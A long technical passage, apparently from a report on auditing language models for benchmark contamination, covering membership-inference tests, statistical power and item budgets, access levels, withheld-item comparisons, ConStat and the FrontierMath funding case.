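Training on paraphrased questions can leave a trace without improving the score. Wei and colleagues trained 1- and 8-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens that included reworded MMLU questions, with a different rewording for each copy. Both models still scored no better than guessing on the original questions. The same procedure did teach the 8-billion-parameter model facts from invented biographies. Given only a person's name, the model could often pick out the right fact, in some cases more accurately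 than a model trained on exact copies. An auditor who finds a trace of paraphrased questions therefore still has to show that training on them affected the score.

### Effects on questions outside the training data

The bound on the number of items assumes that training on some questions doesn't change how the model behaves on the others. Results from the Hubble models mostly support this assumption. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on exposed questions from PopQA (general knowledge), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and PIQA (common sense about physical objects). Accuracy on unexposed questions from the same benchmarks barely changed, apart from small gains on PopQA and under some ways of scoring HellaSwag.

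On WinoGrande, contamination made some answers worse. This benchmark consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. One sentence might be about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large, and its twin about one that doesn't fit because the suitcase is too small. Wei and colleagues added only one sentence from each pair to the training data, and the models then did worse on its twin than on sentences from pairs they had not trained on. Accuracy also fell as the number of copies rose when the researchers added questions in multiple-choice form but tested the model with fill-in-the-blank questions.

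The assumption failed badly for ELLie, a small benchmark about sentences with missing words. Models without the added texts got almost none of its questions right, while contaminated models got more than half right, including questions that had supposedly never been in the training data. Many ELLie questions share the same first sentence, so some of the "unexposed" questions closely resembled exposed ones. The researchers had searched for duplicates but missed these. An auditor who used such questions as clean controls would miss much of the effect of exposure.

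### Trials of the item budget

An auditor plans a test by measuring the efficacy of a score on some items and assuming that it will be similar on others. Shihab and colleagues tested this assumption on six combinations of model and text, with models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They measured efficacy on one set of texts, predicted the power of audits with different sizes and exposed fractions, then ran simulated audits on texts they had held back. The R², which would be 1 for perfect predictions, was between 0.83 and 0.98. On average, predicted and observed power differed by 3 to 11 percentage points. Where power was between 20% and 90%, the range in which an auditor most needs a good prediction, the errors were larger, at 6 to 25 points.

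However, all six combinations failed the text-only check, because a classifier could tell the exposed texts from the unexposed ones with an AUROC of about 0.95. The two groups came from different collections, so they differed in topic and style. The predictions show that the arithmetic works when two groups of scores differ by a known amount, but not that training caused the difference.

The researchers therefore built fairer comparisons. They took 1,400 passages from a single source, either Wikipedia or news articles, split them at random, and continued a model's training on one half, with four copies of each passage. They did this with both sources for six models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Of the 12 combinations of source and model, nine passed the text-only check and the other validity checks. For each of these nine, they asked how many items an audit would need for 80% power if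 a fifth of the items had been exposed and 250 clean passages were available for reference.

The item-budget formula called for between 14 and 72 items, which was too few every time. Actual power ranged from 1% to 74%, and an audit typically needed about 1.7 times as many items as the formula predicted. Efficacy had changed little between sets of texts in an earlier trial of the same kind, so the most likely cause is the formula's normal approximation. The test the researchers used is also slightly stricter than the formula assumes. They did not run the experiments that would separate these causes.

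Their alternative is to simulate the planned audit. The auditor starts with scores from items known to be exposed or clean, draws artificial benchmarks from them with a fifth of the items exposed, and runs the actual test on each. Repeating this at different sizes shows how many items give 80% power. To allow for an unrepresentative set of scores, the auditor repeats the whole exercise on resampled versions and chooses a size that works in about nine out of ten. A second set of known items then serves as a check, and the auditor increases the size by half, or doubles it, if the first choice falls short. Five of the nine combinations show how this compares with the formula:

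| Model and text | Items by formula | Actual power | Items by simulation | Actual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, Wikipedia | 14 | 67% | 30 | 84% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 31 | 69% | 104 | 92% |
| Pythia-160M, Wikipedia | 72 | 74% | 120 | 89% |
| Pythia-410M, news | 26 | 62% | 52 | 79% |
| Pythia-70M, Wikipedia | 22 | 1% | none given | – |

Sample sizes chosen by simulation gave 78.5% to 92% power in eight of the nine cases. Six reached the 80% target, and the other two fell short by less than the measurement uncertainty. A typical audit used about a third more items than it needed. For GPT-2, about 52 items would have been enough. In the ninth case, the simulations never reliably reached 80% power, so the method recommended no sample size. This was the right result, because the score that had looked best on the first set of passages did not work on new ones.

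These budgets are small because the traces were strong. The models had trained on each passage four times, and on little else afterward. Benchmark questions leave weaker traces than encyclopedia passages, perhaps because they are shorter. In another trial, GPT-Neo-125M had an efficacy of 3.50 on Wikipedia passages and 0.59 on SQuAD questions. According to the formula, 250 clean items were too few to reach 80% power for the questions with any number of test items.

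Both methods also need clean items and items known to be exposed. Shihab and colleagues trained the model themselves, so they could create the exposed items. An outside auditor cannot do this, and cannot assume that efficacy measured on a small open model applies to a large commercial one.

### Trying to certify the exposed fraction

Shihab and colleagues also tried out their lower limit on the exposed fraction, which they call a certificate and which holds with 95% confidence. It compares the average score for the audited benchmark, A, with the averages for known clean items, C, and known exposed items, E:

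lower limit on α = (A − C − margins)/(E − C + margins)

Without the margins, the formula would estimate the exposed fraction. If clean items averaged 0.4, exposed items 0.6 and the benchmark 0.45, the estimate would be that about a quarter of the benchmark was exposed. The margins allow for chance error in each average. For a group of n items, the margin is √(4.79/(2n)), and each of the two differences in the formula involves two groups. If the limit is negative, the certificate reports zero.

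Shihab and colleagues applied the certificate to audits of 512 items in the six combinations that had failed the text-only check, and it never produced a limit above zero. The margin is 0.068 for 512 test items and 0.098 for 250 clean ones, so the benchmark's average has to exceed the clean average by more than 0.166 for the limit to be above zero. If a fifth of the items are exposed, the expected difference is only 0.052, even with the largest measured gap between exposed and clean items, 0.26. With the smallest gap, 0.11, the certificate would normally produce a limit of zero even if the developer had trained on the whole benchmark.

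Certifying a fraction of 20% would take at least about 3,500 items in each group, compared with up to 79,000 for a fraction of 10%. In the fairer trials, certifying a fraction of 10% would still take about 5,600 to 8,400 items per group for Wikipedia passages, which produced gaps of 0.34 to 0.42, and about 41,000 for the SQuAD questions in GPT-Neo-125M. Few benchmarks are that large. On a benchmark of ordinary size, an auditor may be able to show that a model was contaminated, but cannot use this certificate to show how much of the benchmark was exposed.

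## What more access buys, and how many queries it saves

An auditor with token probabilities can run any test that needs only generated text, and an auditor with the weights can run any test that needs only token probabilities. More access therefore never weakens the best possible test, but it doesn't always strengthen it, because the extra information may be unrelated to whether the model was trained on the evaluation data.

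### What coarser access loses

Let Y be what an auditor sees for one item with better access, and T what the auditor sees with worse access. An auditor who has Y can always produce T. For example, someone who knows the model's probabilities can draw sample answers from them. According to the data-processing inequality, such a step can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. Applied to separability, this means

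ρ² with T ≤ ρ² with Y

The likelihood ratio for a value of T is an average of the ratios r for all the outcomes Y that produce that value. ρ² is the average squared distance of the ratio from 1. Replacing several ratios with their average cannot increase this quantity, so ρ cannot be larger for T than for Y.

Suppose exposure raises a question's log-probability by half a standard deviation and a tenth of the benchmark was exposed. An auditor who sees the log-probabilities needs about 2,470 items, according to the item-budget formula. If the auditor sees only whether each log-probability is above the clean average, which is true of 50% of unexposed questions and 69% of exposed ones, the efficacy falls from 0.5 to 0.38 and the audit needs about 4,200 items.

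If a model reproduces a long random string from the benchmark, the text alone is nearly conclusive evidence, and access to the model's probabilities adds very little.

The inequality compares the best possible test for each kind of access, so a good black-box test can still beat a poor gray-box one. It also doesn't account for how hard the best test is to find, which matters if a developer has hidden an encrypted copy of the benchmark in the weights.

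### Estimating probabilities from samples

Losing the token probabilities costs far more in queries than in items. With gray-box access, one query returns a token's probability. With black-box access, the auditor has to request the next token many times and count how often it appears. If the true probability is p, the standard error after n draws, as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p)/(np)). For an error of 10%, the auditor needs

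n = 100 × (1 − p)/p

| Probability of the token | Draws needed | Gray-box queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 | 1 |

Estimating the probability of a whole question takes even more draws. For a question of 20 tokens that each have a probability of 0.5, an estimate to within 10% would take about 105 million draws. The auditor can reduce this to about 40,000, or 2,000 per token, by supplying the correct text up to each token and estimating one token at a time. This requires a service that lets the auditor choose the text that the model continues.

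An audit rarely needs such accuracy. A 10% error in a probability shifts its logarithm by about 0.14 bits, which is tiny compared with the natural differences between clean questions. The auditor can therefore accept a rough estimate for each item and average over many items. Rare words are still a problem, because a word with probability 0.01 has a 90% chance of not appearing in ten draws. Its estimated probability is then zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

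Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, deal with this by drawing the next word repeatedly and counting each drawn word according to how close its meaning is to the word in the text. This makes the estimates more stable, but they no longer measure only the probability of the exact word, since drawing a synonym also raises them. They then average the logarithms of the estimates over the passage. They do this for the passage alone, after texts known to be in the training data, and after texts known to be outside it. The membership score is the difference between the last two results, divided by the first.

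They used 100 draws per word on most open models and ten on commercial ones to limit the cost. Even with ten, a 32-word passage takes 960 draws. On WikiMIA-25, a set of 240 passages, their method identified an average of 42% of the training texts across three commercial models at a 5% false-positive rate. The figure was 22% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the average implies about 67% for GPT-5-Chat. Das and colleagues' blind baselines, which see only the text, did well on the original WikiMIA, so these results need to be compared with such a baseline before they count as evidence of training.

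### Adding context from the same dataset

A raw probability mixes up exposure with how predictable a text is anyway. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, try to separate the two by comparing each text with itself. Their method, CoDeC, needs gray-box access:

1. Compute the average log-probability of the tokens in a text.
2. Put another text from the same dataset in front of it and compute the average again.
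3. Record whether the extra text lowered the result.
4. Repeat this for every text. The score is the percentage of texts for which the result fell.

An example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps a model, because the example shows the dataset's format and style. A model trained on the dataset has already learned these, and the example may disrupt its recall of memorised passages. A high score therefore suggests contamination.

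The method takes two passes through the model per text. Zawalski and colleagues tested it on 13 models with 410 million to 56 billion parameters, using datasets known to be in the models' training data and datasets published after the training cutoff. It told the two kinds of dataset apart with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for the plain loss. Scores were stable with as few as 100 texts. Each text contributes a yes or no, so with 100 independent texts the standard error is at most five percentage points.

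Variation among unseen datasets is a bigger problem than sampling error. Most scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, either because they resembled the training data or because their texts were so varied that an example from the same dataset did not help the model. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and advise auditors to compare several models on the same dataset. A model whose score stands out from the others is suspicious even if it is below 80%. This comparison would not reveal contamination that all the models shared.

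A high CoDeC score also doesn't identify which texts the developer used. When the researchers fine-tuned Pythia on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was high even on MMLU questions they had left out. Training on similar synthetic data can have the same effect, and the researchers acknowledge that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data. CoDeC is therefore better suited to detecting familiarity with a kind of question than exposure to particular items.

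### The same comparison from single predictions

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted this idea to black-box access in November 2026. They look only at whether the model's next token is correct:

1. For each text, find the three most similar texts in the dataset and take 100 tokens from each as context.
2. Choose up to 16 positions in the text where the preceding words also occur in the context, giving priority to the longest matches.
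3. At each position, supply the correct text so far and request the next token twice, once with the context and once without it.
4. Record +1 if the context turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it turned a right one into a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.
5. Ignore the zeros. The contamination score is the share of the remaining results that are −1.

An audit of 100 texts takes at most 3,200 requests, because each text needs up to 32.

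The choice of positions matters because most of them produce a zero. Let q be the share of positions where the context changes whether the prediction is correct, and let μ be the average of the +1 and −1 results there. If the auditor chooses W positions at random, the variance of the estimate of μ is

(1/q − μ²)/W

If the auditor could choose only positions that change, the variance would be (1 − μ²)/W. Lau and colleagues found that q was about 0.1, so random selection needs at least ten times as many positions for the same precision. An auditor cannot know in advance which positions will change, but matching words help predict them. In a later experiment with fine-tuned models, predictions changed at 25.3% of the chosen positions in unseen texts, compared with 14.6% of random ones. For texts the models had trained on, the figures were 14.2% and 11.6%. The researchers' method matched the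 accuracy of random selection with about a third as many queries.

Lau and colleagues tested their method on 11 base models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. Its AUROC for whole datasets was 0.952, nearly the same as CoDeC's 0.961, and at a 5% false-positive rate it detected 89% of the training datasets, compared with CoDeC's 70%. These results do not contradict the data-processing inequality, because the methods differ in more than access. CoDeC uses randomly chosen context, and when Lau and colleagues tried random context in their method on two small models, its AUROC for individual texts fell from 0.817 to 0.716.

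### Later texts as controls

The unseen datasets in the comparison with CoDeC were published after the models' training data, so they also differ from it in content, a weakness shared by many membership tests. A classifier that used only the text, without querying any model, had an AUROC of 0.718, although it detected none of the training datasets at a 5% false-positive rate.

False positives were also spread unevenly across datasets. With thresholds chosen to flag 5% of unseen datasets, the black-box method flagged nine of 179 combinations of model and unseen dataset. Six of the nine involved the same collection of patents from 2025, so the method wrongly flagged those patents for six of the 11 models, even though its overall false-positive rate was 5%.

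Lau and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they randomly chose 7 to 10 of 16 text collections, all newer than the Pile, and fine-tuned a model on them for one pass. They did this with four random choices and 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those from the original experiment. "Correct predictions" is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly without context, measured at 32 positions chosen by word matching.

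| Method | Access | Later texts as controls | Random exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDeC | Gray-box | 0.961 | 0.951 |
| Lau and colleagues' method | Black-box | 0.952 | 0.858 |
| Correct predictions | Black-box | 0.791 | 0.923 |
| Min-K% Prob | Gray-box | 0.599 | 0.879 |
| Loss | Gray-box | 0.585 | 0.849 |
| Loss adjusted for compressibility | Gray-box | 0.759 | 0.550 |

With random exposure, the black-box method does clearly worse than CoDeC, and worse than counting correct predictions with the same number of requests. According to the paper, recent fine-tuning on a few collections makes it easy to see how well a model fits them, which favours the simpler scores. In pretraining, by contrast, any one collection is a tiny part of the data. The two columns also involve different models and texts, so the differences between them are only a rough guide. The last method's fall to near chance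 suggests that some of its earlier success came from differences between the texts.

Another experiment shows that the black-box score can track whether a model was trained on a dataset, even when the datasets' text differs greatly. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-410M four times, using GSM8K (mathematics problems), MBPP (programming tasks), both or neither. Text alone is enough to separate the two datasets perfectly. The datasets scored 0.07 and 0.06 when the model had trained on neither, and 0.63 and 0.60 when it had trained on both. When it had trained on only one, that dataset scored above 0.5 and the other about 0.07.

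### Commercial models

Lau and colleagues' audits of commercial models were inconclusive. They audited Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 12 datasets, for at most $133 in total. MMLU scored at or below the 2026 control texts on all five models. For the Kimi and DeepSeek models, even datasets that were probably in the training data, such as Wikipedia, scored close to the controls.

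One reason is that capable models already predict familiar text well. If a model gets nearly every token right without context, adding context can change only a few predictions, and the score depends on those few. Claude Opus 4.5's score on one mathematics benchmark was a perfect 1.00, but it came from three changed predictions in a single text.

The Claude audits also failed because the models usually answered as an assistant instead of continuing the text. The method depends on prefill, which lets a user write the start of the model's reply for the model to continue. In the researchers' tests on open models, the correct token was the top prediction at 73% of positions with prefill, but at under 2% when the text arrived as an ordinary user message. Even with prefill, about 93% of the Claude models' replies without context were assistant answers, and only about 1% of positions had the correct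 token. The scores therefore mostly measured when the models stopped answering as an assistant. Lau and colleagues do not treat these scores as evidence of contamination, and they note that some providers have withdrawn prefill for newer models.

### An earlier version as the control

An auditor who can query a version of the model from before the suspected exposure has a much better baseline than later texts provide. Both versions get the same questions, so differences in the questions' wording cancel out. When Lau and colleagues applied this check to Pythia-410M, the datasets they were about to use for fine-tuning and those they were holding back both scored 0.093. After fine-tuning, the average scores were 0.207 apart. Because there was no gap beforehand, differences between the texts alone could not explain the gap afterward.

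With gray-box access, comparing the model with an earlier version can also reduce the number of items needed. Suppose the log-probabilities of clean questions have the same spread in both versions and a correlation of 0.95. The standard deviation of the change between versions is then only about 0.32 times that of the log-probabilities. An exposure effect of 0.5 standard deviations of the log-probabilities is therefore 1.58 standard deviations of the change, and the number of items needed to detect exposure of a tenth of the benchmark drops from about 2,470 to about 250.

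This calculation assumes the auditor knows how much an unexposed question's log-probability would have risen. A newer model may have improved more in mathematics than in history, for example, so the auditor still needs unexposed questions on the same subjects.

The earlier version must also be early enough to serve as a control. Zawalski and colleagues followed CoDeC scores through the training of OLMo 7B, an open model with saved intermediate versions. The scores for its training datasets rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then hardly changed through the end of training at step 477,000. A version saved after only 2% of training would therefore have been a poor control for data that the developers used throughout. A safer choice is a version whose training ended before the benchmark was published, if the provider still offers one.

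### Fine-tuning the suspect model

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without showing them its weights or probabilities, so an auditor can test how the model reacts to further training. In *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the suspect model complete texts from a dataset before and after fine-tuning it on other texts from the same dataset. They expect the completions to change more if the model had already trained on the dataset, because fine-tuning revives patterns it had partly forgotten. They compare this change with the change for texts known to be outside the training data.

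On the 22 parts of the Pile, this method, called CatShift, had an AUROC of 0.979 for Pythia-410M. The comparison used the Pile's own training and validation texts, so differences in date did not help CatShift tell them apart. For GPT-3.5, Xiong and colleagues used books from BookMIA and got a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁵ for books in the training data and 0.71 for the others. The GPT-3.5 result is weaker evidence, because a blind baseline can also separate the two groups of books.

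Fine-tuning on 600 texts is cheap compared with pretraining, and the researchers estimate that a test on GPT-3.5 costs about $156. But the auditor needs matched texts that were certainly not in the training data, because the statistical test detects any difference between the two sets of changes. The auditor also has to upload the suspect data to the company under investigation.

### Looking inside the model

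White-box access removes the cost of queries to a provider and lets the auditor look for traces of exposure inside the model, not just in its output. For example, the auditor can train a probe, which is a simple classifier, on the model's residual stream to tell suspect questions from reference questions. The residual stream is a list of numbers for each token that every layer of the model updates.

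A probe will use any difference between the suspect and reference questions, including topic and style. *Excess Separability* (Braun, August 2026) proposes a way to correct for this. The auditor reads the residual stream at the end of the question, before the answer, because activations after the answer partly reflect whether the model could solve the question. The auditor then measures how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer and subtracts the pattern found in a placebo comparison between two groups of reference questions. Finally, the auditor shuffles the "suspect" and "reference" labels many times to see how large a result chance would produce.

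In simulations, a simpler version that used the level of accuracy had a false-positive rate between 3% and 99%, depending on how many controls the auditor compared the probe with, such as classifiers that see only the text. The corrected version worked in simulations but not on real models. The placebo correction varied so much that it could create or hide an effect. One p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for this uncertainty. None of the final results showed contamination, even in models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated.

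An earlier probing method by Liu and colleagues did not do much better on these models. Braun cites AUROCs of 0.540 for questions that appeared once in the training data and 0.519 for those that appeared twice, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a benchmark in which every question appeared once would need about 310 questions for 80% power. If only a tenth of them had appeared, it would need about 31,000. Braun leaves open whether language models have any internal signal of familiarity that a linear probe can read.

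An auditor with white-box access still has to find reference questions. Braun requires that someone who sees only the text be unable to tell them from the suspect questions, and notes that most benchmarks have no such reference set.

### Searching the training data

An auditor who has the training corpus can look up each item. For SWE-bench Verified, this would take 500 searches and give a direct count of the exposed items, without reference samples or estimates of clean behaviour. By comparison, certifying an exposed fraction of 10% from a model's behaviour took thousands of items per group in Shihab and colleagues' trials, even with strong signals.

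The lookup reliably finds long exact matches, but as Braun notes, it can miss paraphrased items, which can still raise the score. The auditor must also decide how long a match has to be and whether to ignore punctuation or capital letters. The GPT-3 paper and the paper documenting the C4 web corpus use different matching rules, so their results aren't directly comparable. A search by meaning would find more paraphrases, but someone would have to decide which similar questions count as the same item.

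The search must also cover everything the developer trained on, including fine-tuning data and text generated by other models. If it does, the auditor can compare the model's behaviour on exposed and unexposed items from the same benchmark without guessing which items belong in each group. The two groups may still differ in difficulty.

Developers' public descriptions of their training data are too general to show whether a particular benchmark was included. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's account of the Claude 4 training data. That account lists public web pages up to March 2025, data from third parties and contractors, data from users who had agreed to its use, and data that Anthropic generated itself.

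### Outside assessors

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside assessors work with internal information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get "employee-like access". Anthropic says it cannot publish training information because it is commercially sensitive, and instead offers evaluators "deep access to our information". This could include a search of the training corpus, but Anthropic does not promise one.

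OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Two of them have described limited assignments. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks to examine a handful of models, selected alignment evaluations, safety documents and many transcripts from training and evaluation runs. The list does not include the training corpus, though the transcripts might still reveal contamination if a training task contained a benchmark question. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more, and it will report which requests OpenAI refuses. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, which does not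 require a search for test items.

An assessor who did search the corpus might be unable to publish the evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. A count of matching test items would reveal far less about how a company trains its models, but it would still be non-public information. Anthropic had the right to redact such information from METR's assessment, and OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove it from its report.

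## Comparing scores on disclosed and withheld items

A benchmark's owner can check for inflated scores without the developer's help by withholding some items. If a model does much better on items its developer could have trained on than on similar items the developer never had, the disclosed items probably gave it an advantage. The owner needs only the model's answers, which any evaluation collects, and not its token probabilities or training data.

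### How withheld items leak

Withheld items can reach a developer by agreement, for example when the developer paid for the benchmark. They can also leak during evaluation, because anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to its developer's servers. *TRUCE* (2024) warns that the developer can then use the questions for fine-tuning, and that even a well-meaning developer may struggle to recognise them and filter them out.

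The research organisation Epoch AI faces this problem with FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers "for data security", which is possible only for models with published weights. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which compares GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy, the testers had to use the developers' own web apps. But this kind of evaluation sends the developer only the questions, so a developer who wanted to train on the answers would have to work them out first.

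Withheld items make some parts of an audit easier. Few copies exist elsewhere, so a model is unlikely to have been trained on them through blog posts or forums. The owner can also choose at random which items to withhold. Braun recommends that publishers withhold a random set when they first release a benchmark, because writing a matching set afterwards is expensive.

### How large a gap is detectable

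The basic test compares accuracy on n₁ disclosed items with accuracy on n₂ withheld ones. If both accuracies are close to p, the difference between them has a standard error of about

√(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the true gap must be about 2.486 standard errors, as in the item-budget formula. If the model gets 60% of withheld items right, the owner needs the following numbers of items:

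| Accuracy on disclosed items | Items needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% | 62 |
| 70% | 280 |
| 65% | 1,160 |
| 62% | 7,350 |

The gap also shrinks if the developer trained on only some of the disclosed items. If training on items raises accuracy on them by ten points but the developer trained on only half of the disclosed items, the gap is five points and the owner needs 1,160 items per group instead of 280.

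Most owners withhold far fewer items than they disclose. With 250 disclosed and 50 withheld items, the smallest detectable gap is about 19 points. Unlimited disclosed items would reduce this only to 17 points, because the small withheld group causes most of the error. Splitting the 300 items evenly would reduce it to 14 points.

Testing more models does not make up for a shortage of items. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, has 30 public items and 112 withheld ones. For a single model with about 70% accuracy, the gap would have to be around 23 points to be detectable. Across 28 models, accuracy averaged 3.8 points lower on the public items, with an interval of 1.5 to 6.3 points. But that interval accounts only for the choice of models. All 28 answered the same 30 public items, so if those items happen to be harder than the withheld ones, every model's gap shifts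 in the same direction. *AusClinBench* describes the comparison as a check that the public items are not easier, not as a contamination test.

### Why the split has to be random

If the owner draws the withheld items at random, one group may still be harder than the other by chance, but the standard error accounts for that. It does not account for deliberate selection, such as withholding the newest or hardest items. Suppose each group has 1,000 items and the withheld items are harder by five percentage points. A clean model that scores 60% on the disclosed items will then fail the test about 73% of the time, and more often with larger groups.

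Comparing scores on a benchmark's existing training and test portions may not help, because the two can differ in difficulty, style or construction, as *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) points out.

Auditing a benchmark that is already public requires writing new items. The best-known set of new items is GSM1k, a private counterpart to the GSM8K mathematics problems. *NitiBench+* (2026) reports that several model families did up to 13% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but slight differences between the two sets might explain part of the drop.

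Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, tried to rule out such differences for TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common false beliefs. They could not recreate all of it. Its creators had discarded many questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available. Haimes and colleagues therefore rebuilt only the questions about misconceptions that had not gone through this filter. They revised the new questions until four tests found no significant difference from the old ones:

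- Models from before TruthfulQA's release were about equally accurate on both sets.
- The new questions resembled one another in meaning about as much as the old ones did.
- A trained classifier could not reliably tell the sets apart.
- People shown two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31% of the time, about what guessing would give.

Some of the 20 models tested scored up to 16 points higher on the original questions. The four tests make a large mismatch between the two sets less likely, but failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. For one of the older models, Babbage-002, the difference in accuracy between the sets was −1.2 points, with a margin of 7.4. Two sets that are equally hard for an old, weak model may also differ in difficulty for a stronger one.

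### ConStat

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, accept that the two sets will differ in difficulty and use other models to measure the difference. They define contamination as a benchmark score that does not carry over to similar questions, so what they call contamination is score inflation in the terms used here. Their test has five steps:

1. Choose reference models. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20, from developers including Meta, Microsoft, Google and Mistral, and added an artificial model that guesses at random.
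2. Test them on the original benchmark and on a similar reference benchmark.
3. Sort the scores on each benchmark, pair them by rank and fit a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve, H, converts a score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original.
4. Test the suspect model on both benchmarks and compute δ = original score − H(reference score).
5. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly resampled models and items to see how much δ varies.

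In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The curve converts this to an expected score of 37% on the original benchmark, but the model actually scores 72% there, so δ is 35 percentage points.

The resampling in the last step is called a bootstrap. To get a lower limit on δ with 95% confidence, the auditor doubles the original estimate and subtracts the 95th percentile of the resampled estimates. If the original estimate is 8 points and the 95th percentile is 12, the lower limit is 4 points.

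The reference benchmark determines what kind of inflation the test can find. If it rewords the original questions, a gap means the model depends on their exact wording. If it uses new questions of the same kind, a gap means the model does better on the particular questions in the original benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write both kinds. They also tried other benchmarks for the same skill, such as MathQA for GSM8K, though a gap there is harder to interpret.

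To test ConStat, its developers fine-tuned Llama-2-Instruct-7B and Phi-2 on benchmark questions in many ways. They kept 61 of the resulting models, 46 trained on the original questions and 15 on reworded ones. With new questions as the reference, ConStat detected contamination in 98% of the 61. The best earlier method they tested detected it in 71%, even with thresholds tuned on questions known to be clean. Each model had trained on only half of a benchmark, so they could use the other half to measure the true inflation, and ConStat's estimates matched it closely (R² = 0.94). Because all 61 models were contaminated, these percentages measure power but not the false positive rate.

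Dekoninck and colleagues then tested each reference model against the others. None did significantly worse on reworded questions, but three did on new ones:

| Model | Benchmark | Score | Estimated inflation, in points | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | ARC-Challenge | 69.0% | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | GSM8K | 39.0% | 8.3 | 4.5 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | HellaSwag | 83.7% | 3.1 | 1.3 |
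| Llama-2-Instruct-70B | HellaSwag | 85.6% | 3.4 | 1.3 |

Outside this group, they estimated inflation of about 6 points for Yi-34B on both ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, and about 9 points on GSM8K for the three top-ranked 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

The curve can mislead if the suspect model has different strengths from the reference models. With MathQA as the reference benchmark, Phi-2's score on GSM8K looked inflated by 36 points. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format caused this, because Phi-2 was trained to reason in writing, which GSM8K allows, while MathQA required an immediate choice between options. ConStat also measures inflation, δ, only relative to the reference models. If they are all inflated to the same extent as the suspect model, δ is zero.

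### Benchmarks with a ceiling on honest scores

*How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?* (Ishida et al., 2025) proposes a design that needs no withheld items or reference models. The publisher changes each question so that it has several correct answers, then randomly picks one for the published answer key. For example, "What is 3 × 6?" could become "Work out 3 × 6, then add either 0 or 1 at random." Both 18 and 19 are correct, but the key contains only one. Even a model that always answers correctly would match the key only half the time on average if it had not seen the key, so a score clearly above 50% is evidence that the model has learned it.

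With 500 such questions, a clean model has at most about a 5% chance of matching the key on 269 or more (53.8%). As with coin-flipped pairs, this limit holds for any clean model. The auditor needs only one generated answer per question.

The test works best on models that can already solve nearly all the questions. Suppose a model can honestly solve a fraction s of them, and also remembers the key for a fraction f, regardless of whether it could have solved those questions. Its expected score is

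f + (1 − f) × s/2

The score exceeds 50% only if f, the fraction of the key that the model has memorized, is greater than (1 − s)/(2 − s), where s is the fraction of questions it can solve. A model that can solve 90% of the questions has to memorize about 9% of the key, but one that can solve 30% has to memorize about 41%. On a hard benchmark, a weak model can therefore gain a lot from contamination and still appear uncontaminated. A developer could also ignore the key, solve the questions itself and train the model on both correct answers, which might raise the score to 50% but not above it.

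The ceiling also makes it harder to compare models that weren't trained on the evaluation data. Models that solve 80% and 70% of the questions would score 40% and 35%. If the two scores are treated as independent, telling these models apart takes about five times as many questions with the ceiling as without it.

### The FrontierMath case

OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI did not make this clear when it announced the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. In a comment on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material.

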